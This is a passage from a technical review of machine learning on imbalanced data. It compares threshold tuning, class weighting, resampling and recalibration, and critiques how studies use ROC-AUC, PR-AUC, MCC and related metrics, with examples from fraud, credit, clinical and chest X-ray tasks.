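The TensorFlow tutorial trained a small network with 16 hidden units on these payments, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with each fraudulent payment weighted 578 times as heavily as a legitimate one. The test set had 111 fraudulent payments and 56,851 legitimate ones.

| Training | Threshold | Frauds found | False alarms | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
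| Ordinary | 0.5 | 81 | 11 | 0.910 | 0.786 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 88 | 17 | 0.910 | 0.786 |
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 89 | 45 | 0.910 | 0.786 |
| Class weights | 0.5 | 88 | 134 | 0.948 | 0.673 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 found as many frauds as weighting did, with about an eighth of the false alarms. The tutorial describes weighting as roughly equivalent to changing the bias or the threshold. By the formula above, the equivalent threshold would be 0.0017, so some of weighting's 134 false alarms come from a very low effective threshold. Weighting also changed the ranking, since it raised ROC-AUC but lowered PR-AUC. This suggests that it moved some low-ranked frauds up and let more legitimate payments in near the top. These results come from a single run of each method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

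*Threshold optimization and random undersampling for imbalanced credit card data* (2023), a study of the same payments, tested five classifiers, none of them a neural network. It compared training on the original class ratio with training on data undersampled to ratios between 1:81 and 1:1. The test data kept the original ratio.

| Classifier | PR-AUC, original ratio | PR-AUC, trained at 1:1 | ROC-AUC, original ratio | ROC-AUC, trained at 1:1 |
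|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.859 | 0.593 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| XGBoost | 0.826 | 0.712 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.735 | 0.960 | 0.977 |
| Logistic regression | 0.759 | 0.603 | 0.974 | 0.977 |

The paper concludes that balanced classes with the default threshold give the lowest PR-AUC for every classifier. PR-AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the threshold can't explain this result. The random forest is a narrow exception, since its PR-AUC was slightly lower at 1:3 (0.731) than with balanced classes. Tree depth may also have contributed to CatBoost's large drop, because its trees were five levels deep at the original ratio and only one level deep at 1:1. Overall, PR-AUC is still clearly lowest with balanced classes, a pattern that ROC-AUC alone would not have shown.

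The study also allows a direct check of the ln k formula. A model trained on all the data, with the threshold set to the prevalence, found 90% of the frauds and flagged 1.5% of honest payments. A model trained on data undersampled to 1:1, with a threshold of 0.5, found 91% and flagged 3.4%. If undersampling only shifted the logits, the two models would make the same predictions. The extra false alarms are probably the result of discarding negatives.

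### The 2026 credit study

Tanna and colleagues report a more favourable result for balancing. They compared four tree-based models with five pretrained tabular models, such as TabPFN, on data from Home Credit (about 307,000 loan applications, 8% of which defaulted) and Lending Club (about 533,000 loans). The pretrained models take labelled rows as context.

They filled the context in seven ways, using between about 1,000 and 50,000 rows. On Home Credit, a context with the original class ratio gave an MCC of about 0, while a balanced context of 50,000 rows gave between 0.19 and 0.26. They attribute the gain entirely to the balanced context and say the comparison with tree-based models is fair because those models use their default threshold. But balancing the context shifts the scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and the tree-based models got no such adjustment.

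They did not test a lower threshold. The ideal-scorer formulas can estimate its effect from each model's ROC-AUC, using the 8.1% prevalence implied by the accuracy of the models that predicted no defaults. The estimates below cover thresholds from the prevalence to the value that gives the best MCC.

| Model on Home Credit | ROC-AUC | Reported MCC | Estimated MCC with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
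| XGBoost | 0.719 | 0 | 0.18–0.19 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.055 | 0.20–0.21 |
| OrionMSP v1.5, balanced context | 0.700 | 0.197 | 0.16–0.17 |
| OrionBix, balanced context | 0.733 | 0.192 | 0.19–0.21 |
| OrionMSP, balanced context | 0.738 | 0.213 | 0.20–0.21 |
| TabICL, balanced context | 0.771 | 0.245 | 0.23–0.25 |
| TabPFN, balanced context | 0.786 | 0.258 | 0.25–0.27 |

For four of the five pretrained models, the estimate is close to the reported MCC, so the formulas seem to describe these data reasonably well. Changing the threshold alone would probably have raised XGBoost's MCC from 0 to about 0.18, nearly matching OrionBix and closing about 70% of the gap with TabPFN. The rest of TabPFN's lead comes from its better ranking.

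On Lending Club, XGBoost had the highest ROC-AUC (0.718) but a recall of only 7.2% and an MCC of 0.117. The best pretrained model had an MCC of 0.203. The same formulas give XGBoost an MCC of about 0.22 at a lower threshold, which would rank it first on MCC.

Balancing also improved the ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do. Averaged over the five pretrained models and all context sizes, ROC-AUC on Home Credit was 0.734 with a balanced context and 0.703 with a random one. The likely reason is that a balanced context of 10,000 rows contains 5,000 defaults, while a random one contains about 800. SMOTE, which adds synthetic defaults instead of real ones, averaged 0.690. On Lending Club, balancing raised ROC-AUC by 0.01.

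A model with a limited context has a good reason to take more positives from a large data set, but that reason doesn't apply to a network that already trains on every available positive.

### Whether rebalancing improves the ranking

Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on many tabular data sets. SMOTE gave a higher G-mean (the geometric mean of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly) in 83.5% of the pairings of data set and learning method. It gave a higher ROC-AUC in 49.7% and a higher PR-AUC in 34.3%. One would expect this pattern if SMOTE mostly acts like a lower threshold. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04.

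Resampling gives better results with weaker learning methods. Intharah and colleagues also describe a 2019 benchmark by Kovács on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees and from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines. These gains can't come from a change in threshold. They make sense for single trees, because balancing can stop pruning from reducing a tree to one node. The benchmark did not include a strong ensemble method. Buda and colleagues' gains from oversampling in image networks also suggest that balancing sometimes helps learning itself.

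*Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (Haluška, Brabec and Komárek, 2023) tested 16 resampling methods on 23 data sets, using automated software to choose and tune the classifier. Training without resampling beat many of the methods, but on most data sets at least one method beat training without resampling. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the benchmark compared 81 configurations of the resampling methods with a single baseline, and some would win by luck.

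Some published gains from oversampling are errors that arise when researchers oversample before splitting off the test set, which puts copies or blends of test cases in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting preterm birth, in which near-perfect results fell sharply once the reviewers split the data before oversampling.

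### Well-tuned ordinary training

In 2023, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues argued in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* that many methods designed for imbalanced data had only beaten badly tuned baselines. They used the same modern training routine for every method, with small batches, varied image distortions and slightly softened labels. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test sets after training with 100 images of the most common class for each image of the rarest.

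| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 84.9 | 47.7 | 78.6 |
| Class weights | 81.8 | 42.1 | 71.4 |
| Resampling | 82.1 | 42.8 | 72.1 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 47.1 | 74.9 |
| Best earlier special method | 85.1 | 47.3 | 78.3 |
| Best new combination | 86.0 | 48.9 | 79.2 |

Ordinary training matched the best earlier methods and clearly outperformed class weights and resampling. It also fitted all the training images, so the differences arose on new images. Small batches helped most when the imbalance was severe, even though many contained no images of the rarest classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches reduces overfitting.

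Their measurements of the networks' features offer a reason for the poor results of weighting and resampling. With both methods, the features of rare-class training images gathered more tightly around their class average than with ordinary training, which is a sign of overfitting to those few images. (The paper's text says that ordinary training was worse in this respect, but its own table shows the opposite.)

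These tasks had at least ten classes, and none of the methods compared only moved the decision boundary of the ordinarily trained network. The results therefore support careful tuning but do not show what a threshold change would add. Similarly, a later benchmark of more than 40 methods on 57 tabular data sets, published in 2026 and cited by Intharah and colleagues, found that no method was best across all settings.

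### Why class weights fade

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images were classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most weights. Networks trained with different class weights gave the same label to 82% of test images on average, about the same as networks that differed only in their random initialization (78%).

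The formula for ln w helps to explain this. It assumes groups of look-alike cases with mixed labels, where the best logit is finite. A large network can fit every training case and then keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger. A weight of 256 shifts the logit by ln 256, or about 5.5, which matters when typical logits are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. For linear classifiers on separable data, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest cases of both classes, regardless of where it began or how the cases are weighted.

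Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network weights, which limits the growth of the logits, restored part of the effect of reweighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Batch normalization preserved some of the effect in a residual network, but they could not identify why.

The effect of class weights can take far longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. A BERT language model needed more than 100 epochs to settle, although people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Class weights can therefore still matter in practice, but their effect depends on when training stops, which makes it hard to choose the right weight.

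In a further test, Byrd and Lipton removed images from one class and weighted the remaining ones to compensate. After long training, the weights did not balance the predictions, which were still influenced by the class ratio of the training images. Undersampling should therefore keep working where the effect of weighting fades. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) supports this in theory, but also mentions the drawback of ignoring part of the data.

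Later theory has largely confirmed that the effect of reweighting fades as training continues. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that long training with weighted cross-entropy leads to the same solution as training without weights. The 2025 and 2026 papers both cite earlier work in which other changes to the loss, such as rescaling each class's logits inside it, do have a lasting effect.

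### Calibration after rebalancing

When rebalancing does shift the scores, it makes the predicted probabilities too high. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured this on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. They retrained published models after balancing the classes to 1:1 and tested them at the original ratio. The median change in ROC-AUC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

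Their calibration intercepts show where the damage comes from. The intercept is roughly the amount one would have to add to the logits to make the average risk correct, so a negative value means that the model overestimates risk. If balancing only added ln k, the intercept should be about −ln k:

| Task and model | −ln k | No balancing | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
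| Diabetes survey, neural network | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Coronary disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The results of undersampling match the formula in all four cases. The neural network, trained on 253,680 survey answers, had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 without balancing and 0.82 after undersampling, while its Brier score rose from 0.098 to 0.183. Oversampling and SMOTE had much less effect on the gradient boosting model. This may be the same weakening effect that Byrd and Lipton saw, because a flexible model that fits its training cases closely changes little when given extra copies of them.

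By contrast, undersampling raised a random forest's ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care. But PR-AUC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the top of the ranking probably got worse.

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) is less worried about SMOTE. Liu tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five data sets and measured the average gap between scores and observed frequencies. The gap was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. On a data set with 34 positives and a class ratio of 1:70, undersampling increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.395.

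Liu attributes that last figure mainly to the tiny training set, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave 0.397. But drawing a balanced random sample is also undersampling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of undersampling from that of the small training set. The shift in the scores is enough to explain most of the gap. After balancing, even the ideal scorer would average about 0.3, although only 1.4% of cases are positive.

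Recalibration can repair much of this damage. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on held-out data, reduced SMOTE's gap from 0.061 to 0.021. Liu also found that the exact correction for undersampling, which subtracts the known shift, does not work for SMOTE. However, a 2025 simulation study by Carriero and colleagues, cited by Andersen and colleagues, found that standard recalibration could not fully correct the damage.

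Recalibration also removes the gain from rebalancing at the default threshold. In Liu's tests, SMOTE raised F1 from 0.530 to 0.546, but Platt scaling then lowered it to 0.511 because the scores of rare positives dropped back towards their true, low probabilities. In *Does deep learning model calibration improve performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification?*, however, Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2021) found that calibration improved results at a threshold of 0.5 for image networks trained on ratios up to 1:5 and tested on balanced data. It made no significant difference after they tuned the threshold.

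## Studies that compare the metrics and surveys of their use

Studies that compare these metrics mostly agree on the numbers but differ in what they recommend. Several attribute an effect to a metric when it actually comes from the threshold or the test data.

### Simulated scores at 1:1 and 1:10

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated five classifiers, ranging from random to perfect, by drawing random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times.

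Two of the five have the same ROC-AUC but differ at the top of the ranking. In the one with "good early retrieval", the negatives' scores cluster near 0 and the positives' scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. In the one with "poor early retrieval", the positives' scores cluster near 1 and the negatives' scores can fall anywhere. The score distributions imply these values:

| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
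|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PR-AUC at 1:1 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| PR-AUC at 1:10 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| False alarms at 10% recall, 1:10 | 1 | 260 |
| False alarms at 50% recall, 1:10 | 630 | 1,600 |
| False alarms at 90% recall, 1:10 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier focus on the point where the classifier with poor early retrieval has found half the positives. Its ROC curve is the same at both class ratios, so a reader of the ROC plot could easily miss that false alarms rise from 160 to 1,600 and precision falls from about 75% to 25%.

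They also conclude that the classifier with good early retrieval is better at both ratios. That is true up to a recall of 72%, where the curves cross. At higher recall, the classifier with poor early retrieval raises fewer false alarms.

### A gene-finding program tested on two data sets

Saito and Rehmsmeier then retested MiRFinder, a published program that looks for the genes of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. They compared it with three similar programs and with RNAfold, a general tool for predicting how RNA folds.

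The test set from the original MiRFinder study has 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 fakes with the same building blocks in shuffled order, a ratio of 1:13.5. Saito and Rehmsmeier built another test set from a worm genome, with 111 known microRNA genes and 13,444 other candidates, a ratio of 1:121.

| Program | ROC-AUC, shuffled set | PR-AUC, shuffled set | ROC-AUC, worm set | PR-AUC, worm set | Lift, worm set |
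|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 | 12.9 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 | 6.6 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.801 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 4.3 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.015 | 1.8 |

On the worm set, RNAmicro has the highest ROC-AUC, but MiRFinder has twice its PR-AUC. MiRFinder can find a quarter of the genes at a precision of about 25%, or about 28 genes and 84 false positives. A laboratory that can check only about a hundred candidates should therefore prefer MiRFinder, but it would have chosen RNAmicro if it had compared only ROC-AUC.

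Saito and Rehmsmeier also say that the ROC plot for the worm set suggests no problem, while the precision-recall plot shows very poor performance. This claim is less convincing, because ROC-AUC fell sharply for four of the five programs. The class ratio can't cause such a fall, so the worm set must be harder for them, probably because real genome sequences resemble microRNA genes more than shuffled ones do. MiRFinder's PR-AUC therefore fell from 0.945 to 0.106 because the negatives were both harder and more numerous. RNAmicro shows the effect of the class ratio more clearly, since its ROC-AUC rose slightly while its PR-AUC fell from 0.559 to 0.054.

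The paper describes every program except MiRFinder as close to random on the worm set. The PR-AUCs are tiny, but RNAmicro's is more than six times the no-skill level.

### How the metrics respond as positives get rarer

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses simulations to argue for ROC-AUC. In these simulations, F1 rises with prevalence, even for random guesses, and rises more steeply than versions of F1 that give more weight to either recall or precision.

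Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, mapped the values of four metrics for every combination of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly. They used the class ratios of real benchmarks, in which anomalies make up between 0.19% and 90% of the test data.

One region of the maps by Hermary and colleagues corresponds to a nearly collapsed classifier, with recall below 10% and more than 90% of negatives labelled correctly. F1 is very low there at every class ratio. ROC-AUC and MCC, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1, are both about 0.5, the no-skill level for each.

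However, they apparently calculate both areas from a single threshold. Their ROC-AUC therefore equals balanced accuracy and, unlike an ordinary ROC-AUC, responds to collapse. On balanced data, their PR-AUC can reach 0.75 for a classifier that finds no positives, because it is the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 to a precision of 0.5. Davis and Goadrich warned about this interpolation error.

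Their map for 5% anomalies shows how demanding F1 becomes. With perfect recall, F1 reaches 0.5 only if the classifier labels nearly 90% of negatives correctly. (The paper's text says about 60%, but the formula gives an F1 of 0.21 there.)

Hermary and colleagues also scored random predictions 100 times at each ratio. At the extremes, the runs with a ROC-AUC above 0.5 exceeded it by about 0.25 on average, and the researchers warn that a single run could look deceptively good. An average excess of 0.25 is what one would expect with a single case of the rare class, because ROC-AUC is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 100 such cases, the average excess would be about 0.02. The warning therefore applies to datasets with very few cases of the rare class, not to all extreme ratios.

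The four metrics had very similar maps when anomalies made up 10% to 28% of the data. When anomalies made up 5.8% or less, the maps were less similar, and those for F1 and ROC-AUC differed most. The choice of metric therefore matters more when positives are rare.

### Best thresholds from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million

In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated scores for positives and negatives from two fixed distributions and varied only the share of positives, from 1% down to one in a million. The simulation at the lowest prevalence had 20 positives and the equivalent of 20 million negatives.

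The thresholds that maximised F1 and MCC both rose as positives became rarer. With moderately separated classes, the F1 threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.99 and the MCC threshold from 0.53 to 0.99. With well-separated classes, both rose from 0.43 to 0.84.

The ideal scorer's best F1 threshold instead falls, from 0.39 at 1:1 to 0.08 at 1:127, because its scores fall as positives get rarer, whereas Nikolopoulos kept the scores fixed. In both results, a case needs stronger evidence to pass the best threshold as positives get rarer. For the ideal scorer, the likelihood ratio needed is about 0.6 at 1:1, 4 at 1:17 and 11 at 1:127.

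Nikolopoulos considers this drift a structural defect of F1 and MCC, but whether it is one depends on how the harm of a miss changes with prevalence. If the harm stays the same, it makes sense to demand more evidence as positives get rarer. Nikolopoulos assumes instead that the harm is inversely proportional to prevalence, and gives credit regulation as an example, since defaults among supposedly safe loans attract special attention.

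The paper proposes a metric that fits this assumption:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\alpha \times \text{false positive rate} + 1 - \alpha}.$$

The user sets α between 0 and 1 to express how much false alarms matter. The formula does not include the class ratio, so for fixed scores the best threshold stays the same as positives get rarer. With α = 0.5, the ideal scorer would find 85% of positives and raise false alarms on 34% of negatives. With one positive per 127 negatives, that means about 4,300 false alarms for every 85 positives found, which many users could not handle.

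Nikolopoulos also tested the metrics on consumer loans, 6.6% of which defaulted. He kept a tree-based model's predicted probabilities fixed while lowering the share of defaults in the test set in steps to 0.1%. The best threshold ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 for F1 and from 0.07 to 0.71 for MCC. Some of this spread is probably noise, because only 42 defaults remained at the lowest share.

The new metric's best thresholds averaged between 1% and 4%, depending on α. The paper calls them stable, but relative to their mean they varied about as much as the best thresholds for F1 and MCC. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.35 to 0.52 for the new metric, 0.34 for F1 and 0.40 for MCC.

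The paper also reports that as positives get rarer, ROC-AUC approaches 1 and the best threshold for balanced accuracy shifts. With fixed score distributions, neither ROC-AUC nor that threshold depends on prevalence, so these changes must come from how the simulation sampled its cases.

### Benchmarks on real data

*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compares five metrics on data sets about card fraud (0.17% positives), yeast proteins (1.35%) and high ozone levels (about 3%). The researchers tested four classifiers, none of them a neural network, each without resampling and with four oversampling methods, which gave 20 combinations per data set. The metrics were ROC-AUC, PR-AUC, MCC, F2, which is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, and the H-measure, which averages the loss from misclassification over a range of assumed error costs.

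They then used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly each pair of metrics ranked the 20 combinations. τ is the share of comparisons on which two metrics agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Pair of metrics | Fraud | Yeast | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC and PR-AUC | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ROC-AUC and MCC | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
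| PR-AUC and H-measure | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| MCC and F2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| MCC and H-measure | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The paper concludes that MCC and F2 should be the main metrics for data like these, with PR-AUC and the H-measure as supplements, and that ROC-AUC should not be a main metric. But low agreement between metrics shows only that the choice matters, and doesn't establish which metric is right. Some agreement between MCC and F2 is also expected, because both are computed from the same labels at the same threshold.

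The paper's most striking example is logistic regression on the fraud data. With SMOTE, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.968, an MCC of 0.227 and 2,019 false alarms. With ADASYN, a related oversampling method, it had the same ROC-AUC but an MCC of 0.126 and 6,595 false alarms. The paper criticises ROC-AUC for not penalising false alarms.

A better explanation is that oversampling raised the logits by up to ln 578 (about 6.4) while the threshold stayed the same. A higher threshold would probably remove most of the false alarms. On the yeast data, oversampling raised logistic regression's PR-AUC and H-measure but lowered its MCC, which also suggests that the threshold was too low.

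Small test sets are another problem. The yeast data contain only 20 positives, so a 30% test set has six. With six positives, the standard error of the ideal scorer's ROC-AUC is about 0.07. Nine of the 20 combinations had a ROC-AUC between 0.85 and 0.90, but they could not be reliably separated on a test set this small, even if their true ROC-AUCs differed by 0.05.

The paper also says that comparisons between pairs of negatives dominate ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC contains no such comparisons, because it compares only positives with negatives.

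A less extreme example comes from *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, which tested a random forest on a bank's marketing data. Accuracy was 0.903 and ROC-AUC was 0.916, but PR-AUC was 0.586 and MCC was 0.446. On credit card default data, accuracy was 0.815, ROC-AUC was 0.757, PR-AUC was 0.523 and MCC was 0.385. The paper attributes the higher accuracy and ROC-AUC scores partly to the large number of true negatives.

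That is correct for accuracy but not for ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the class ratio. About 12% of the bank's customers accepted its offer, so a classifier that always predicts a refusal has an accuracy of 0.88. The PR-AUC of 0.586 is also better than it looks, since it is five times the no-skill level. If the scores of the two classes followed normal distributions of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.916 would correspond to a PR-AUC of about 0.68 at this prevalence. Most of the gap between the two areas therefore comes from their different scales, and the rest suggests that the forest is somewhat weak at the top of its ranking.

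*Temporal and Behaviour-Aware Multimodal Modelling for Hour-Ahead Hypoglycaemia Prediction During Ramadan Fasting* shows how the class ratio affects the scores of neural networks that predict low blood sugar. About 4% of the original test cases were positive. On a subset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, PR-AUC and F1 were much higher for every network, while recall hardly changed.

### Which metrics papers use and what they cite

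Saito and Rehmsmeier examined the metrics used in 33 genome-wide studies that trained two-class support vector machines on large, imbalanced data sets. Of these, 22 used ROC curves or ROC-AUC. Four used precision-recall curves or their area, and three of those four also used ROC curves or ROC-AUC. The other ten studies used only single-threshold metrics. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (2023) also finds that most studies rely on standard metrics, and it calls for new ones designed for rare events.

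The advice to use PR-AUC for imbalanced data has nevertheless become common. McDermott and colleagues looked for its origin in more than 1.5 million preprints and in papers from several machine learning conferences. Keyword searches found 8,244 preprints that mention both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. Two language models picked out those that call PR-AUC better for imbalanced data, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Including papers from a manual search, they found 424 that make or repeat the claim.

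Of the 424 papers, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only works that do not make that claim. The other 122 (29%) cited at least one work that does.

Papers most often credited Davis and Goadrich (144 times) with the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better metric when classes are imbalanced. Davis and Goadrich argued that the curve itself can be more informative in that case, but did not claim this about the area. McDermott and colleagues consider the difference important because a curve shows many possible trade-offs, while an area reduces them to one number.

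*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* also wrongly credits Davis and Goadrich with proving that PR-AUC is strictly more informative when positives are rare. It attributes McDermott and colleagues' paper to other authors and cites it for the view that PR-AUC's sensitivity to prevalence is an advantage, which is nearly the opposite of what McDermott and colleagues argue.

McDermott and colleagues also sorted the reasons some of the papers gave for preferring PR-AUC to ROC-AUC. Twenty papers said ROC-AUC is too optimistic, 17 said PR-AUC focuses more on the positive class, and 14 said PR-AUC ignores true negatives. McDermott and colleagues reject all three as grounds for a general preference.

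The search found many papers that repeat the advice without support. It covered only papers that make the claim, so it gives no estimate of how many researchers disagree with the advice.

### Experiments on fairness between groups

McDermott and colleagues also tested their theorem that PR-AUC can favour a group in which positives are more common. They simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%, starting from a ROC-AUC of about 0.85. At each of 25 steps, they tried 15 random shuffles of neighbouring scores and kept the one with the best overall result.

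Selecting by PR-AUC improved results for the group with more positives and lowered the other group's ROC-AUC, while selecting by ROC-AUC improved results for both groups. This supports the theorem, but each group had only 100 people. The group with 1% positives therefore had about one positive, whose rank alone determined that group's ROC-AUC.

They then trained XGBoost models on four real data sets, including census incomes and hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar shares of positives. When the shares differed more, models with a high PR-AUC favored the group with more positives more often than models with a high ROC-AUC did. The effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905), but that correlation is based on only eight combinations of data set and attribute.

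### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Some of the disagreements are factual, and simple calculations can settle them. In Richardson and colleagues' simulations, ROC-AUC did not depend on the class ratio, but it does change when a test set gains negatives that are easier to classify than the existing ones. *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric* (Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich, 2019) describes how this happens in ecology, where researchers can extend a map beyond the area where a species lives.

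Suppose a classifier has a ROC-AUC of 0.85, and an ecologist doubles the number of negatives by adding places that the classifier ranks below every positive. ROC-AUC rises to 0.925, although the classifier is no better at the difficult cases. PR-AUC stays the same because none of the new negatives ranks above a positive. This is a good argument for PR-AUC and doesn't conflict with Richardson and colleagues' result. Sofaer and colleagues add that no single metric gives an absolute score that people can compare across data sets.

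In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* (2021), Adhikari, Normand and colleagues rightly warn clinical researchers that ROC-AUC and accuracy can mislead. They also say that machine learning algorithms generally aim to maximise ROC-AUC, but most neural classifiers minimise cross-entropy.

Whether a metric *should* change with the class ratio depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier separates patients equally well in two hospitals needs a metric that ignores the ratio, such as ROC-AUC. A doctor who has to act on the alarms in one hospital needs to know what share of them are false. That share depends on the ratio, so precision or PR-AUC is more suitable. MCC suits someone who has already fixed a threshold and wants to judge the predicted labels. In the fraud benchmark, it would have revealed the problem of 6,595 false alarms to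 a bank, which neither ROC-AUC nor PR-AUC could do.

Cost-based measures ask users to state their purpose as a number. Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 show what this adds. The table gives the lowest total cost each can achieve with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, if a false alarm costs 1:

| Cost of a miss | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
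| 2 | 1,450 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 5,280 | 5,280 |
| 30 | 9,560 | 6,720 |

The classifier with good early retrieval is better if a miss is less than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and the other is better if a miss is more than ten times as bad. Their ROC-AUCs are equal, and PR-AUC is always higher for the classifier with good early retrieval, so neither area identifies the better classifier for every user. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the classifier with poor early retrieval does best by labeling everything negative.

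People often can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The H-measure doesn't require them to, because it averages over many possible ratios of how bad the two errors are, but it does require an assumption about how to weight those ratios. In its "neutral" setting, which the 2026 benchmark used, only 2.8% of the weight goes to cases where a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That is a strange choice for fraud detection, which is listed in the benchmark as a task where misses are much worse.

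It is still unclear how often the choice of metric changes which classifier ranks first in practice. The low agreement between ROC-AUC and PR-AUC in that benchmark suggests that it happens often, but two of the three data sets had fewer than 60 positives. Separating real disagreement between the metrics from chance would require larger test sets.

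## Rare-positive tasks where the metrics disagree

Several studies of rare-positive tasks report enough numbers to work out what went wrong. Some of their classifiers show decision collapse or something close to ranking failure. Others rank cases well and find most positives, but negatives are so common that most of their positive calls are false alarms.

### Chest X-rays

The chest X-ray network of Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, which made no positive calls for 11 of 14 findings in 12,000 test images, comes with the fullest set of numbers. Averaged over the findings, ROC-AUC was 0.729, PR-AUC was 0.135 and recall at the 0.5 threshold was 1.9%. These are eight of the findings:

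| Finding | Prevalence | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Lift | Recall at 0.5 | Precision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 1.8% | 0.849 | 0.104 | 5.8 | 0 | – |
| Enlarged heart | 2.7% | 0.830 | 0.184 | 6.8 | 0 | – |
| Effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 12.1% | 0.827 | 0.413 | 3.4 | 14.3% | 60% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.9% | 0.738 | 0.138 | 2.8 | 1.2% | 35% |
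| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 10.9% | 0.729 | 0.221 | 2.0 | 0 | – |
| Hernia | 0.2% | 0.725 | 0.011 | 5.4 | 0 | – |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 1.5% | 0.674 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 0 | – |
| Infiltration (hazy patches) | 17.5% | 0.660 | 0.298 | 1.7 | 11.0% | 42% |

The network does best on edema by ROC-AUC, on effusion by PR-AUC and on enlarged heart by lift. Effusion has the highest PR-AUC largely because it is common. If the scores for positives and negatives followed two normal curves of equal width, as in the ideal scorer, the ROC-AUC and prevalence would imply a PR-AUC of about 0.18 for enlarged heart and 0.16 for edema. The reported value for enlarged heart matches, but edema reached only 0.104, so its highest-scored cases include more negatives than its ROC-AUC suggests.

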